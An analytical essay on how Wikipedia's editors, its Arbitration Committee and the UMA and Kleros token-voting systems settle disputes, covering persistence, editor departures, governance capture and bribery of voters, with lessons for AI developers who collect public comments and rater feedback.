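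With a fixed group of editors, the model always reaches consensus, though it can take an extremely long time. At intermediate values of μ, the consensus is closer to one of the extremes than to the middle. A steady supply of new editors can keep the conflict going. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate that editors can reach a consensus that isn't a compromise.

### Whether persistence wins

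On the talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues saw the same few editors argue with each other while hardly ever changing their opinions. Latecomers had little chance of joining this group. The researchers thought debates rarely ended on their merits and usually stopped because outsiders intervened, people were exhausted or one side clearly outnumbered the other.

The claim that persistence wins is an impression from reading discussions, without counting how they ended. The figures on edit wars can't confirm it because they measure activity, and two equally stubborn opponents can dominate an article for years without either getting the text they want. To show that persistence wins, researchers would have to record which wording each editor wanted, check which wording survived, and compare persistent editors with others who had equally good arguments. Neither Yasseri's group nor Im's did this.

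The evidence from individual cases is mixed. For *Wikipedia in Wartime*, Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024) interviewed 13 experienced editors who worked on articles about the Russia-Ukraine war. One had spent many days trying to get the main article to call Zelenskyy "president", as it did Putin. Opponents replied that the article should not use the word a second time. "I gave up eventually," the editor said. Another editor, who was sympathetic to Russia, created a three-sentence article without sources about a war memorial in Donetsk. Other editors approved its deletion in October 2022. The article reappeared in November, and many anonymous users complained on its talk page, but by February 2023 it was gone again.

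The difference may lie in the rules. Wikipedia has clear requirements for sources, but a president's title is a small matter of style, and both sides can find something to cite. Persistence probably helps most when the rule is vague and few outsiders are watching. Wikipedia also restricted the war articles to accounts at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits. The interviewees agreed that this reduced disruption, but experienced editors could still apply the rules selectively, and they did more damage than newcomers.

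### When the losing side leaves

Over many years, the outcome may depend more on which editors are still there to argue. English Wikipedia's article on homeopathy at first described the views of advocates and critics without taking a side. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". In a sample of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, the introductions generally moved towards rejecting fringe views, and none moved the other way.

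One explanation starts with early editors disagreeing about whether the ambiguous neutrality policy meant presenting both sides or following mainstream science. In 2005 and 2006 the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that deals with misconduct, ruled on disputes over climate change and pseudoscience, and most of the prolific editors it punished were on the fringe side. Experienced editors, many of them from the winning side, then wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical claims, which made later disputes easier to win.

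Some of the losers kept fighting until they were banned, others left, and others adapted. Since experience and numbers both help on Wikipedia, every departure weakened the losing side. By 2017, so many of its editors had gone that Wikipedia's editors could vote to ban the *Daily Mail* as a source for statements of fact, after earlier attempts to ban such sources had failed. They banned 38 more sources over the next four years.

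Departures alone can enlarge the winning side's majority. Suppose 60 editors favor one reading of a rule, 40 favor another, and the majority wins. Each year 10% of the winners and 20% of the losers leave, nobody joins, and nobody changes their mind. The winners' share grows from 60% to 73% after five years and 83% after ten.

The main evidence for this explanation is that, after votes on how to treat fringe topics, editors who had voted for the fringe side left at a higher rate. The change also began long before 2016, which makes the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election unlikely causes. It is unclear how many people left because they had lost. Some may have left because they worked badly with others, and might have left even if they had won.

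Research on articles about US politics also suggests that departures matter more than persuasion. In *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016) found that contributors tended to edit articles slanted against their own views, and that experienced contributors became less extreme over time. But a later paper by the same researchers, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, attributes 80% to 90% of the moderation in content to changes in who contributed, and only the rest to people moderating their own views.

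The departures made Wikipedia more accurate on homeopathy, because evidence can settle whether a remedy works. But a group can also lose dissenters who are right. The Croatian edition has the same core rules, yet it came to lend credence to pseudohistory. As with Taobao's jurors, losing dissenters does the most harm on contested questions. If dissenters left a discussion about how much space an article on abortion should give to moral objections, the remaining editors would see a consensus.

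Decisions about sources can involve both kinds of question. According to Johnson and colleagues, English Wikipedia's editors accept HuffPost as reliable except on politics. Banning an outlet that invents stories makes articles more accurate. It may also reduce the space for a political view that few other outlets represent, because under the neutrality policy, editors judge a view's prominence by what reliable sources publish.

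### Politically mixed groups

If a wide range of views improves articles, these departures make articles worse even for readers who agree with the winners. The best-known evidence comes from Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017). *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* scored each editor from −1 to +1, based on how much text they had contributed to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. An article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores, which measures how far apart they were. A program estimated the article's quality on Wikipedia's six-grade scale.

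Across more than 220,000 articles, higher polarization was associated with higher quality, even after the researchers controlled for length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors. One additional unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The factor of 19 applies to a one-unit increase in variance, which is the difference between a group with identical scores and a group split evenly between the two extremes. Among all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would multiply the odds by 19^0.04, or about 1.12.

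The talk pages suggest how mixed groups might produce better articles. Editors in these groups debated at greater length and with less hostility, concentrated on fewer subjects and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Balance also seems to matter, since editors who responded to a survey described bitter conflicts between lone dissenters and like-minded groups, which often ended with a ban. A side that has already lost most of its members may therefore find it even harder to keep the rest.

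These findings are observational. Editors chose their own articles, and the articles that attract both sides may differ in other ways. The political scores were also crude. Among 28 American respondents, their correlation with stated party preference was just 0.35. The program predicted the grade that Wikipedia's editors would give an article, and matched it exactly in 63% of cases, but it did not check whether the article was true or fair.

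Recent publications mostly repeat the finding. Johnson and colleagues rely on it in their advice to researchers, and *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research, counts it among the most exciting work on article quality. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) adds that political divisions seemed to be a strength of the Serbian-language edition. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier work that traced bias on Wikipedia to the limited diversity of its editors. An experiment that randomly assigned editors to mixed or like-minded groups would be a much stronger test of the finding.

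### Open comment on AI behavior

Suppose an AI developer invites public comments on whether its chatbot should take a side on eating meat. As on Wikipedia, people choose whether to take part and how often to write. If 20 of 500 participants write half the comments, a summary based on the number of comments will give those 20 as much weight as the other 480. The developer should count how many people support each position, not just how many comments do. Requiring established accounts would make it harder for a coordinated minority to appear larger than it is, but would also keep out newcomers.

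Staff who wrote the policy under discussion are too involved to act as closers, so the developer would do better to appoint outsiders in advance, pay them and publish their reasons. A language model could spare the closers much of the reading by summarizing thousands of comments. The closers would still have to check the summary, because an argument missing from it can't affect the result.

Departures become a bigger problem with each round of consultation. People whose view lost the first time have less reason to come back, and the developer could easily mistake their absence for growing agreement. To check, the developer can ask everyone from the first round the same question again, including those who have dropped out, and compare how many people each side has lost. It should also survey a random sample of users, since people who volunteer comments may differ from those who never do.

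Persistence can help correct factual errors. A pharmacist who keeps pointing out a wrong dosage should prevail over 50 people who haven't checked it. In a dispute about eating meat, comments can alert the developer to arguments it has overlooked, but the number of comments is a poor guide to public opinion.

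## Arbitration and capture on Wikipedia

Editors of English Wikipedia who can't settle a dispute by talking can ask the Arbitration Committee to step in. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, created the committee in December 2003, and editors elect its 15 members. It can reprimand editors, bar them from an article or a whole topic, or ban them from the site. It may only judge how editors behaved and leaves the text of articles to other editors.

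### How a content dispute becomes a conduct case

Wikipedia editors once fought over whether Charles Darwin's article should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) recounts that the dispute went through two polls, comments from outsiders and a request for mediation before it reached the Arbitration Committee, where it generated more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors for a month for failing to cooperate and barred one of them from articles about either man, but they did not decide whether the birthday belonged in the article.

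Most long arguments about text give someone a reason to complain about conduct. Editors lose their tempers, or undo each other's changes more than three times in a day, which Wikipedia's rules generally forbid. An editor who wants to remove a sentence can then file a case against the person who keeps restoring it. If the Arbitration Committee bans that person, the sentence may disappear even though no arbitrator has considered whether it was accurate.

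### Which editors the committee removes

Hoffman and Mehra analyzed 268 decisions from January 2005 to September 2007. The arbitrators found anti-social conduct, such as insults and harassment, in 65% of the cases. They found edit warring and similar refusals to seek consensus in 47%, violations of editing policies in 42%, and impersonation, such as using several accounts to feign support, in 28%.

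The committee was fairly lenient. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the chance of a ban from the whole site at about 16% in a typical case. This fell to 6% if the arbitrators found only violations of editing policies, and rose to 38% if they found both impersonation and anti-social conduct. Bad editing was more likely to lead to a ban from a subject, raising the chance of one from 15% to 40%.

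Hoffman and Mehra conclude that the process removes people who make life miserable for others and keeps those who break editing rules but still want to write an encyclopedia. They consider it useful that the second group can keep arguing, because articles improve through argument.

The study can't show whether the committee treated everyone alike, because it takes the arbitrators' findings as given. If they overlooked a popular editor's insults, those insults would not be in the data. The researchers also did not record how long each party had been editing.

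### Whether well-connected editors escape sanctions

In *Canceling Disputes*, Grisel (2023) examined how an editor's standing affected the outcome. He collected all 524 cases that the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and interviewed 28 people, including arbitrators and editors they had sanctioned. He measured each party's social connections by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's policies and governance, because people active there tend to be prominent and know many others. The median party had made 1,170 such edits, plus 218 on the related discussion pages.

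Grisel then compared these counts across sanctions and found that, from admonishments up to site bans, editors with harsher sanctions tended to have lower counts. Two sanctions did not fit this pattern. Warnings, the lightest sanction, went to editors with low counts, and administrators who lost their special powers had a median of 2,738 policy edits, more than twice the overall figure. Grisel sets both aside because only administrators can lose those powers, and because established editors know the rules too well to need a warning. Excluding them is reasonable, but the pattern then covers only five of the seven sanctions.

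Connected editors may behave better, as Grisel acknowledges. The sociologist James Coleman argued that people in close-knit groups know the norms well and have many acquaintances who would punish a breach. In 2017, Piskorski and Gorbatâi applied this idea to Wikipedia and found that editors in dense networks had their edits undone less often, and that when someone did undo an edit, a third person was more likely to restore it. They attribute this to better compliance with norms, but loyal friends could also explain it.

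The timing of the counts could also produce the pattern. Grisel took them from XTools, a collection of editing statistics, and does not say whether he stopped counting when each case ended. Suppose two editors each have 1,000 policy edits at the end of their cases. The committee bans one and admonishes the other, who then makes 200 more a year. Ten years later their counts are 1,000 and 3,000, even if the arbitrators knew nothing about either editor.

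The interviews are better evidence. One arbitrator told Grisel that the committee gives longtime contributors "more leeway", and a former member said it was very hard to resist if enough people pushed for an outcome. An editor whom the committee had sanctioned said it was easier to restrict one person than a hundred. The arbitrators' statements are more credible than complaints about cliques from people who lost, because arbitrators have little reason to invent a weakness in their own work.

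Outsiders may submit statements in a case, so a disputant's supporters can weigh in. In a case about an editor's automated edits, 18 otherwise uninvolved people submitted statements, and many of them praised or criticized his past work. Wikipedia prohibits canvassing, which means notifying people to sway a discussion. But one long-standing editor told Grisel that the editor's own circle kept its conversations off the site, and an insider described a disputant who prepared her allies for months before filing a case, which she won.

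Grisel calls the result "dispute cancellation", because the arbitrators want to end the fight more than to establish who was right. In Wikipedia's guide to arbitration, the stated aim is to "break the back" of the dispute.

Grisel may partly be describing the same habit as Hoffman and Mehra. An arbitrator told Hoffman and Mehra that he considered whether a user contributed enough to make up for the trouble they caused. Under that approach, years of good work earn leniency, and the friends who vouch for the work also show how many people a ban would upset. To separate merit from popularity, researchers could remove the names from the disputed edits, ask independent assessors to propose a sanction, and compare it with the one the committee imposed.

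### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

English Wikipedia's committee at least has to face elections, but on Croatian Wikipedia a small group of administrators gained control of elections too. This capture, meaning lasting control of a procedure by one group that then uses its rules against opponents, lasted from at least 2011 to 2020. Jasenovac was a camp where Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War. During the capture, the Croatian edition's article came to call it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

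For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed 15 people, mostly editors and administrators, to find out why the Croatian edition of Wikipedia was captured but three editions in languages Croatian speakers can understand were not. The figures below are monthly averages since 2016.

| Edition | Active editors | Devices used to read it | Position according to the study | Captured? |
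|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million | Attractive target, closed leadership, weak rules | Yes |
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million | Attractive target, open leadership, detailed rules | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million | Less attractive target | No |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million | Less attractive target | No |

The researchers identify three conditions that together made capture possible. One is that the edition was worth controlling. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had many readers and an audience for national history. The Serbo-Croatian edition had fewer readers and attracted people tired of nationalist disputes, and the Bosnian edition served a smaller population.

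Another condition was a closed leadership. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats, who can appoint and remove administrators, after two months. On Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, most of the founders had become much less active by 2007, and one member of the group that replaced them was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat. Newcomers could rise only through personal ties to this group.

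Another leading administrator then installed friendly colleagues, including two checkusers, who use technical data to detect fake accounts. One of the checkusers later fabricated such data to try to clear the administrator. The group also used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

The third condition was a lack of formal rules. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing administrators, and voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits. Croatian Wikipedia had no removal procedure and no policy on when administrators could block people. Its administrators still cited rules when it suited them. One cited a policy against hate speech when blocking an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias.

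This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on comparing two editions that also differ in other ways. Serbian Wikipedia had many more editors, a local support organization and, according to one editor, about equal numbers of liberals and right-wingers. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because administrators who can block anyone have little reason to write rules limiting that power. The researchers interviewed people in English or by email, and two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles did not reply.

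In *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, Bri and Bayer object that the study draws on a single case. They ask whether a shared edition would have been safer and point to Chinese Wikipedia, which serves several regions, converts automatically between their writing systems and has a policy against regional bias. But a shared edition doesn't guarantee safety either, since the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned several Chinese administrators in 2021 over "infiltration concerns".

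### How outsiders ended the capture

Croatian editors who lost a dispute had no one to appeal to within their own edition, because the people they were complaining about controlled it. They could appeal to editors of other editions through a request for comment on Meta, a site that Wikipedia's editions share. Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that editors had been complaining since about 2007 and the press since 2010. In November 2020, one of these requests finally led to the leading administrator being banned from all editions. Other administrators lost their positions, and editors who had left began to return.

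The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report in June 2021, after volunteers had removed the leader. The expert confirmed the bias and recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the related editions and consider merging with them. He also called the failure of the requests for comment, and the lack of an adequate alternative, a "significant weakness" in how Wikipedia's editions govern themselves.

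New administrators then added basic rules on their own conduct, although the blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022. One editor told Kharazian and her colleagues that he could now write about minority languages in Croatia, which would have been impossible before. Outside appeal eventually worked, but an appeal that takes over a decade is of little use to the people who lose in the meantime.

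### Limits on editing about Israel and Palestine

English Wikipedia's arbitration committee has tried to limit the influence of small groups without taking a side. On 23 January 2025 it closed a large case about articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It banned eight editors from the topic, two of them pro-Israel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). The offenses included insulting people, misrepresenting sources and closing debates to lock in a change. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* explains that the bans were not meant as a judgment on content.

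Bri (2025) reports in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* that the arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the whole site. A majority instead chose a suspended ban, which the committee could activate quickly after a new complaint.

The committee also introduced a "balanced editing restriction", which administrators can impose on people who concentrate too heavily on the topic. In any 30 days, at most a third of such an editor's edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages may be in the topic area. The restriction doesn't cap the number of edits about the conflict, so an editor can make 300 by making at least 600 elsewhere. A determined editor could meet the quota by correcting spelling in unrelated articles.

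Editors had already found ways around an older restriction, the threshold of 30 days and 500 edits also used on articles about the war in Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post reported that in December 2024 the committee found some editors had canvassed for support outside Wikipedia and encouraged others to game this threshold.

Off-site coordination is hard for arbitrators to investigate because they can't see private chats. In April 2025 they banned two more editors from the site after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a pro-Palestinian group's chat channel. Jewish Journal, which had published the dossier, reported the outcome in *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) and noted that some editors found the decision "toothless" and the committee slow.

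A ban on canvassing can also make it harder for people to change the rules. In June 2026, Wikipedia indefinitely banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had promoted an initiative against bias towards "currently disfavoured views and groups". Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'*, reports that editors attributed the ban to canvassing outside the site, which Sanger denies. Whether or not this ban was justified, a minority can hardly change a rule without seeking support, and the existing editors decide when seeking support counts as canvassing.

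There is little evidence on whether the 2025 measures worked. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group that has long criticized Wikipedia's coverage, complains in *Damage Done* (2026) that nobody has reviewed the work of banned editors. According to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026), the group found that 91% of one banned editor's changes remained intact. A ban does not undo an editor's past changes, but the figure means little without knowing how many of those changes were biased and how many edits by comparable editors survive. It also doesn't show whether the fighting has eased. To find out, researchers would have to compare reverts and complaints before and after January 2025 with those in another disputed topic.

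### Who controls the raters

A developer that writes the rating guidelines, chooses and removes the raters, and hears their complaints has much the same powers as the Croatian administrators had. This matters less if the raters are only meant to apply the developer's own policy. If the developer presents the ratings as the public's views, people have good reason to ask who holds these powers.

The guidelines can settle a contested question before anyone rates an answer. If they tell raters to mark down moralizing, raters who think eating meat is wrong would have to penalize an answer that agrees with them. The developer would then record a consensus that its own wording had produced. People from both camps should therefore help write the guidelines, and the developer should publish them along with any later changes.

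A feedback project can reasonably remove raters who share accounts, submit ratings by script or agree in advance how to rate. But on a contested question, low agreement with other raters is not a good reason to remove someone. Whoever decides on a removal should see the evidence without the rater's name, seniority or list of supporters, which would reduce the favoritism that Grisel's interviewees describe. A rater who repeatedly misapplies the policy on medical advice could lose access to medical questions but keep rating other questions, much as the Arbitration Committee bars editors from a subject.

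Raters also need an appeals body outside the developer. It should be able to inspect the records, reinstate raters and order changes to the guidelines, and it should have to decide within weeks. It could also check how many raters from each camp the developer has removed. If the developer removed 4% of one camp and 12% of the other, the difference might have an innocent explanation, but the staff who made the decisions shouldn't be the only ones to judge that.

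When a developer removes a rater, the rater's past ratings stay in the training data, just as a banned editor's changes stay on Wikipedia. The developer should therefore record who gave each rating. If an investigation finds that a group coordinated its ratings, the developer can discard them and retrain the reward model. It can also restore the ratings of honest raters it wrongly removed.

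## Votes weighted by tokens: UMA and Kleros

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, and they sometimes lose patience before a dispute is settled. UMA and Kleros pay people to vote on disputes and fine those who vote for the losing side. Both run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Voters need digital tokens, which anyone can buy, and those with more tokens have more influence.

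UMA's best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires. Each share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 70 cents suggests that traders see about a 70% chance of that answer winning. After the event, somebody has to determine which answer won.

### How UMA settles a bet

According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, usually $750. Others then have two hours to challenge it with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A first challenge only leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges the second proposal too, UMA's token holders debate the question for a day or two on the chat platform Discord and then vote for about 48 hours. If they side with the proposer, the proposer also gets half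 of the challenger's bond. Anyone who proposes an answer too early loses the whole bond.

To vote, people have to stake tokens, or lock them up as security. UMA's technical document *DVM 2.0* describes a voting system in which each staked token carries one vote. Voters submit encrypted choices and reveal them afterwards. An answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens; otherwise, the question goes to another round.

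When UMA introduced this version in 2023, it set the penalty for a losing or missed vote at 0.1% of the voter's stake. The winners share the penalties in proportion to their stakes. If voters with 80% of the staked tokens choose Yes and the rest choose No, the No voters lose $1 for every $1,000 staked and the Yes voters gain 25 cents per $1,000.

### Kleros's randomly drawn jurors

Kleros draws a small jury for each dispute instead of polling all token holders. People stake tokens in a court for a particular subject, and a larger stake makes them more likely to be selected (Hochgürtel, 2026, *Guessing Is Not Judging*). The jurors review the evidence and vote without seeing each other's votes. The majority decides the case, and jurors in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority.

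The losing party can pay to appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so a jury of three is followed by panels of seven and then 15. The final ruling also determines which of the earlier jurors gain or lose tokens. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a review of prediction market designs, argues that larger panels on appeal have a practical advantage, because they make a verdict more expensive to capture only when a dispute persists.

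There is little evidence on how often Kleros's jurors are right. Rahman and colleagues write that systems such as UMA and Kleros have settled billions of dollars, but that figure measures how much the systems are used, not how accurate they are. A fair test would give the same disputes to Kleros's jurors and to professional arbitrators, with neither group knowing the other's decision.

### Predicting the other voters

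Both systems rely on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other may both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious choice is called a focal point, or Schelling point. The designers of UMA and Kleros expect the truth to be a focal point for voters who can't coordinate, so that each votes for the true answer because they expect the others to. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives this as the reason for encrypting votes.

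But the payment depends only on the other votes. Let q be the chance, in a voter's eyes, that Yes will win, W the reward for voting with the winners and L the penalty for voting with the losers. The voter can expect

- q × W − (1 − q) × L from voting Yes
- (1 − q) × W − q × L from voting No

A voter expects to earn more by voting Yes whenever q, the chance they give Yes of winning, is above one half. A voter who is 90% sure that Yes is true but thinks No has a 70% chance of winning therefore expects to earn more by voting No.

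The two considerations agree when the evidence is public and easy to check, everyone reads the question the same way, and nobody expects the others to be biased or bribed. They diverge when one voter notices something that the rest will probably miss, or when voters expect a shared prejudice to decide the vote, which Hochgürtel calls a "phony focal point".

Hochgürtel also argues that most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the answer were obvious. The argument is more convincing for a contract dispute between two companies than for UMA, where a stranger can start a dispute by proposing an answer too early.

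Encrypting votes does little to stop voters from following each other if large holders can announce theirs, as a Polymarket bet in March 2026 shows. Traders had put about $12 million on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a call. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, Devor (2026) reports that the implied chance of Yes rose to 96.5% without any fresh news, apparently because someone with about 10% of the votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and No won.

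### The p-plus-epsilon bribe

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that can overturn such a vote at no cost to the briber. Suppose each voter gets $10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise, and the true answer is Yes. The briber promises $11 to everyone who votes No, payable only if Yes wins. This is called a p + epsilon attack because the bribe is the normal payment, p, plus a little extra, epsilon.

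| A voter's choice | Payment if Yes wins | Payment if No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $10 | $0 |
| No, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| No, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting No, whatever the others do. If all voters vote No for that reason, No wins, everyone collects the normal $10, and the briber owes nothing. The briber only needs to hold enough money to make the promise credible. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote No and still lose, so $550 is enough.

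If losing voters pay a penalty, the bribe has to cover the penalty as well as the missed reward. In the 80–20 example above, a UMA voter with $100,000 staked who votes No loses $100 and misses a $25 reward, so a promise of slightly more than $125 would cover both. The encryption doesn't prevent bribery, because voters reveal their choices afterwards and the briber can see whom to pay.

The argument assumes that voters care only about this payment and that no single vote changes the result. But many people would refuse to vote for a falsehood. A large holder may be able to change the result, and has more to lose if a scandal lowers the token's price. At Kleros, the briber would have to win over a larger panel at every appeal.

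### When manipulation pays

Voters can also profit by betting on a false answer and then voting for it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how much stake it takes to deter this. Let G be a group's gain from the false outcome, W the total stake in the vote and α the share of it that the group needs to control the result. If the group later loses the stake it used, manipulation pays when

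G > α × W

With $10 million staked and a threshold of 65%, the gain would have to exceed $6.5 million. Liu and colleagues applied this to 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026, using the total value of open bets as a rough ceiling on the gain. In 24 of them, this value exceeded the stake needed to control the vote.

That is less than 1% of the markets, but UMA doesn't meet the condition about losing the stake. The winning answer counts as correct by definition, so a successful group keeps its tokens and collects the other side's penalties. Its main risk is that the token's price falls. If the scandal cut the price by 5%, holders of $6.5 million in tokens would lose $325,000, and they would profit from the manipulation if they gained more than that. But one group rarely holds all the bets on an answer, so the value of open bets overstates what it could win.

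Rahman and colleagues warn that successful attacks could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper. By May 2026, the price was 98% below its 2021 peak, and all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million.

### False results and unclear questions

In March 2025, Polymarket traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading reached about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed yet when someone proposed settling the market as Yes. Others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters chose Yes. Liu and colleagues classify this as a wrong settlement because public evidence showed it was too early to decide.

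Reports differ on the large holder behind the result. The figure most often repeated is 5 million tokens in three accounts, or about a quarter of the votes, while other reports describe a single wallet that had become one of UMA's largest. Both may be right if some people counted one wallet and others counted everything they attributed to its owner. A quarter of the votes is far below the 65% threshold, so other people must have voted Yes too. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may do this because they are afraid to choose the truth once a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer.

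The biggest winner on this market reportedly made only about $55,000. Five million tokens would be worth about $2.55 million even at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, so the threat of losing them all should have deterred anyone who wanted only that profit. Polymarket refused to refund the losers, although it had refunded losers in a 2024 dispute over whether Barron Trump was involved in creating a cryptocurrency. The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token* reports that Polymarket publicly declared UMA's voters wrong in that dispute.

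A different kind of dispute arose when traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the photographs, but according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, some participants called the outfit a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or matching pieces. Trading exceeded $200 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first went to Yes, then to No after UMA intervened, and that people alleged manipulation both times. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the allegation. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that one large trader admitted to betting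 on UMA's decisions instead of the facts.

In 2026, Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any of it by the end of May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that the price of Yes rose to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification that the date of confirmation counted, not the date of the sale, and the price fell almost to zero. The market resolved to No, and some traders sued. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

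More honest or careful voters could have prevented the mineral deal result, but they would not have helped with the suit question because voters had no agreed definition of a suit to apply. Polymarket says its clarifications cannot change a question's fundamental intent, but once people have placed bets, any clarification of an unclear rule decides who gets the money.

Clearer wording at the start would help in some cases. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market whose outcome depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. But it is hard to foresee which words will matter. Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which were later disputed. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

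### Voters who have placed bets

A few wallets hold most of UMA's votes. Rahman and colleagues found that the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question. The top five controlled 45.6%, so they could not decide a question alone, but they could block a decision because the remaining votes would fall short of 65%.

UMA voters can vote on disputes over their own bets. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of these voters, which also appeared as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one in five disputes. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's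 May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) adds that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

Devor found such conflicts far more often. In a random sample of 50 votes, 36 (72%) involved voters with live bets, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. A sample of 50 would normally be within about 13 points of the true figure, so chance can't explain the difference between 72% and about 20%. The two newspapers may have linked wallets differently, or the Journal may have included disputes that ended before a vote.

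People who sincerely think Yes is true will also bet and vote Yes, so the match between bets and votes doesn't prove dishonesty. Lambur told Devor that these votes did not change any outcome. That is plausible for small holders, who can't change a result and so have little reason to vote against their own judgment. The conflict of interest matters more when one of the ten largest wallets has a bet. Since votes and bets are on public blockchains, researchers could remove the votes of people who had bets from each count and see whether the winning answer still reaches 65%.

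Polymarket replied that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the past year and that penalties deter false votes. The percentage is useful for judging the platform as a whole, but it includes many markets with obvious answers. There were 354 votes in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. Voters on the losing side are penalized even if they were right, and the penalty is only 0.1% of their stake. Someone with $100,000 staked and $5,000 riding on a close vote would hardly be deterred by the risk of losing $100.

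### Premature proposals and a second level of review

Most UMA votes don't involve suits or secret bets. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes from before June 2026 by result.

| Result of the vote | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to decide | 1,792 | 53.93% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.77% |
| No | 640 | 19.26% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.05% |

In more than half the cases, then, voters found that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. This is usually easy to check, so voters who try to predict the majority should vote the same way as voters who look for the right answer. For the other cases, the count shows only what voters decided and not how often they were right, so the mineral deal would appear as an ordinary Yes.

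Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote for routine cases and adding a layered review. Anyone who considers a result false could post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers. The reviewers would not reverse the payout, but they could take the stakes of those who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate people who lost money. Voters would then have to consider what an independent reviewer might find, as well as how the majority will vote.

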